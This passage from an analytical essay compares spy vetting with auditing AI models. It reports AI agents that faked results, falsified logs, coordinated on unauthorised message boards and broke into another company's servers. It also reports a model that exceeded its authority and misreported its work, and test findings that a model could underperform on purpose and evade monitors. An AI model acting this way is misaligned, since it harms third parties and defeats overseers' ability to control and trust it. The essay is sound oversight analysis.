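This is better evidence of motive than investigators had about most spies. The agents wrote down their reasons as they acted, whereas many of the motives in Herbig's study were given by people who had already been caught. But METR listed serious weaknesses in its analysis. Its analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied about 5 percent of the attackers. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading, and METR could not rule out that the copies had misled it. Its staff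 did not have time to check the classifications in detail. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked results, although the ones METR found were small and obvious tests.

Analysing those transcripts took about $400,000 of computing, or about $300 each. They were exceptionally long, and most runs would cost much less to check. At $300 each, though, reviewing the 10,000 false alarms in the hypothetical would cost $3 million.

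Identical copies of an AI model would allow a check that has never been possible with a suspected spy. Investigators could put new copies in the same situation, tell half of them how the scoring really worked, and count how many still attacked. METR could not try this with the model responsible for about 95 percent of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

### Whether test results predict later conduct

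Validating tests of AI models should be easier than carrying out the missing study of clearance holders, because AI agents leave logs. The results published so far only partly validate these tests.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. Sol's result is consistent with what it had done in July, but Astra's is a forecast that nobody had yet had time to confirm. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already understood, so Astra's score is weak evidence about kinds of failure that no one has seen.

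OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, which are closer to ordinary work than artificial tests are. Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But a flag doesn't confirm misbehaviour, and a model that hid its misbehaviour better would also draw fewer flags.

A proper validation study would record each model's scores before release, count the confirmed misconduct in its logs afterwards, and check whether the scores predicted it. As with clearances, the worst scorers would leave no later record, because companies fix or withdraw them. A company could fill this gap, as a bank can with trial loans, by running a rejected model in a sealed environment full of worthless secrets. The July attack is a reason to seal that environment carefully.

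### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found more of it in GPT-6 Astra than before. Apollo therefore wrote that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer, a publication about AI. The results don't show whether Astra behaved well because it is well aligned or because it recognised the test.

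Clearance applicants know they are being vetted, but investigators can look at years of their conduct from before they applied. A new model has almost no such past. Nearly everything its developer knows about its conduct comes from training and tests, so a habit of behaving differently in tests would make most of that evidence unreliable.

Auditors hoped that written reasoning would help with this, and in July it did. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. One wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR thought that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train models on their reasoning might explain why the agents were so open.

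OpenAI announced on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better, scoring 60.9 percent on a measure of this ability compared with Sol's 16.1 percent, according to Forkast, a trade publication. It is also less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning. In tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. The model's system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

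These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade the monitors, so they concern what it can do, not what it is inclined to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary text, and its other tests suggested that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But inspectors read a model's reasoning to learn its inclinations, and they can no longer rely on that reasoning as much. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote in the system card that if Astra covertly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

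OpenAI concluded that developers need audit methods beyond reading the chain of thought. The alternatives have also done worse against models that resist. In a 2025 trial by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only converse with models failed to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose. In *AuditBench*, penalising confessions during training removed most of the best tools' advantage when models had learned their behaviour from example conversations, but not when they had learned it from written descriptions.

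Reading activations is the most promising answer in principle, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. People can learn to change their breathing during a polygraph, and nobody has yet shown how far a model can change its activations to mislead a probe. If Forkast is right that Astra's design makes its internal traces harder to read, Astra's developer may have made this kind of inspection more difficult even if the model does nothing to evade it.

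### How soon anyone notices a change

Divorce, debt or resentment of a manager can gradually change an employee's loyalty. A released model's weights stay the same unless its developer trains it further, so the slow change that turned Ames into a spy after 23 years at the CIA has no direct counterpart. A model's conduct can instead change suddenly, either when the developer releases a new version or within a single run because of something the model reads.

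The July agents are an example of the second kind. They started with separate tasks, and many were trying to cheat, but they had no plan to attack Hugging Face. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent quickly joined in. A test of the same model the day before would have found no intention to attack, because that intention came from what the other agents wrote.

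OpenAI took weeks to deal with its agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which began in training in May. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage in the shared software store, and security staff began an investigation the next day. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages, and on 7 July it restarted the experiments. By the evening of 8 July agents had set up new boards, and on 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

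The delay should be judged against how fast the subject can do harm, and by that measure two months gave the agents ample time. They got from an empty message board to another company's servers in under three days. Hanssen had 21 years, but he was one man who had to copy documents and leave them in parks. The outage was also a lucky break, as Prime's arrest for another crime was for GCHQ.

The equivalent of continuous vetting would be monitoring every run as it happens. OpenAI says it now does this for all outside use of Astra that involves software tools. Agents leave much fuller records than clearance holders, whose private conversations appear in no database. OpenAI has not published how quickly the monitors notice a problem or how often they raise false alarms. The million-run calculation suggests that the false-alarm rate will determine how much attention staff can give each alarm.

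### Contesting a verdict on every copy

Inspectors can repeat a test on identical copies of a model, but a mistaken decision about the model also applies to every copy. If a developer wrongly approves a model with a harmful goal, all its users get the same flaw at once, and if it wrongly rejects a good one, everybody loses the use of it. A clearance decision covers only one person, and another agency can still judge the next applicant correctly.

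OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had shown more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor had (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

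In clearance terms, this was a security-risk case, not a loyalty case. OpenAI did not claim to have found a hostile goal, and it did not need to, because an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work is a risk whatever the reason. The tests also leave the motive open. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", its tendency to give up on hard tasks. Persistence and overreach may have the same source, since an agent that won't give up on a task will meet more limits it might ignore. This is only a guess, but it would fit the July attack, in which impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

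The decision also shows that a good test result for one version of a model doesn't guarantee the same from the next. At the start of the month, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorised target in the test OpenAI built after the attack. The next version, which had nearly the same name, fell short on staying within its authority.

Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI was right about GPT-6.1 Astra, because they cannot run the model and do not know which tests it did worse on. Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the press accounts do not name them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes. OpenAI gave up a product launch, which is some evidence that it took the findings seriously. Decisions to release a model deserve more suspicion, because the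 company judging the risk also wants to sell the model. The Foreign Office was in a similar position when it judged the risk of an ambassador whom the Prime Minister had already announced.

A refused contractor has a reason to demand a hearing and the knowledge to argue the case. A rejected model has nobody in that position, and the people most exposed to a wrong approval are members of the public who never see the test results. Independent investigators would have to act for them, but METR's work at OpenAI was subject to the company's restrictions. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to seven questions, and could remove any information that was not already public. It also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

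METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing without explanation, and praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. But METR also admitted that some of its edits were influenced by the fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Depending on such invitations can make it harder for investigators to report freely. Shortly before it began work at OpenAI, METR had proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and that they be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

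Research benchmarks are far easier to contest. Sheshadri and colleagues published their models, training data and investigator, so anyone who doubts the 58 percent can run the audits again. A security agency could never publish its files on real applicants. Developers do not usually publish their most capable models either, for commercial reasons and because others might misuse them. Outsiders can therefore check the method in full but need permission to check its most important uses.
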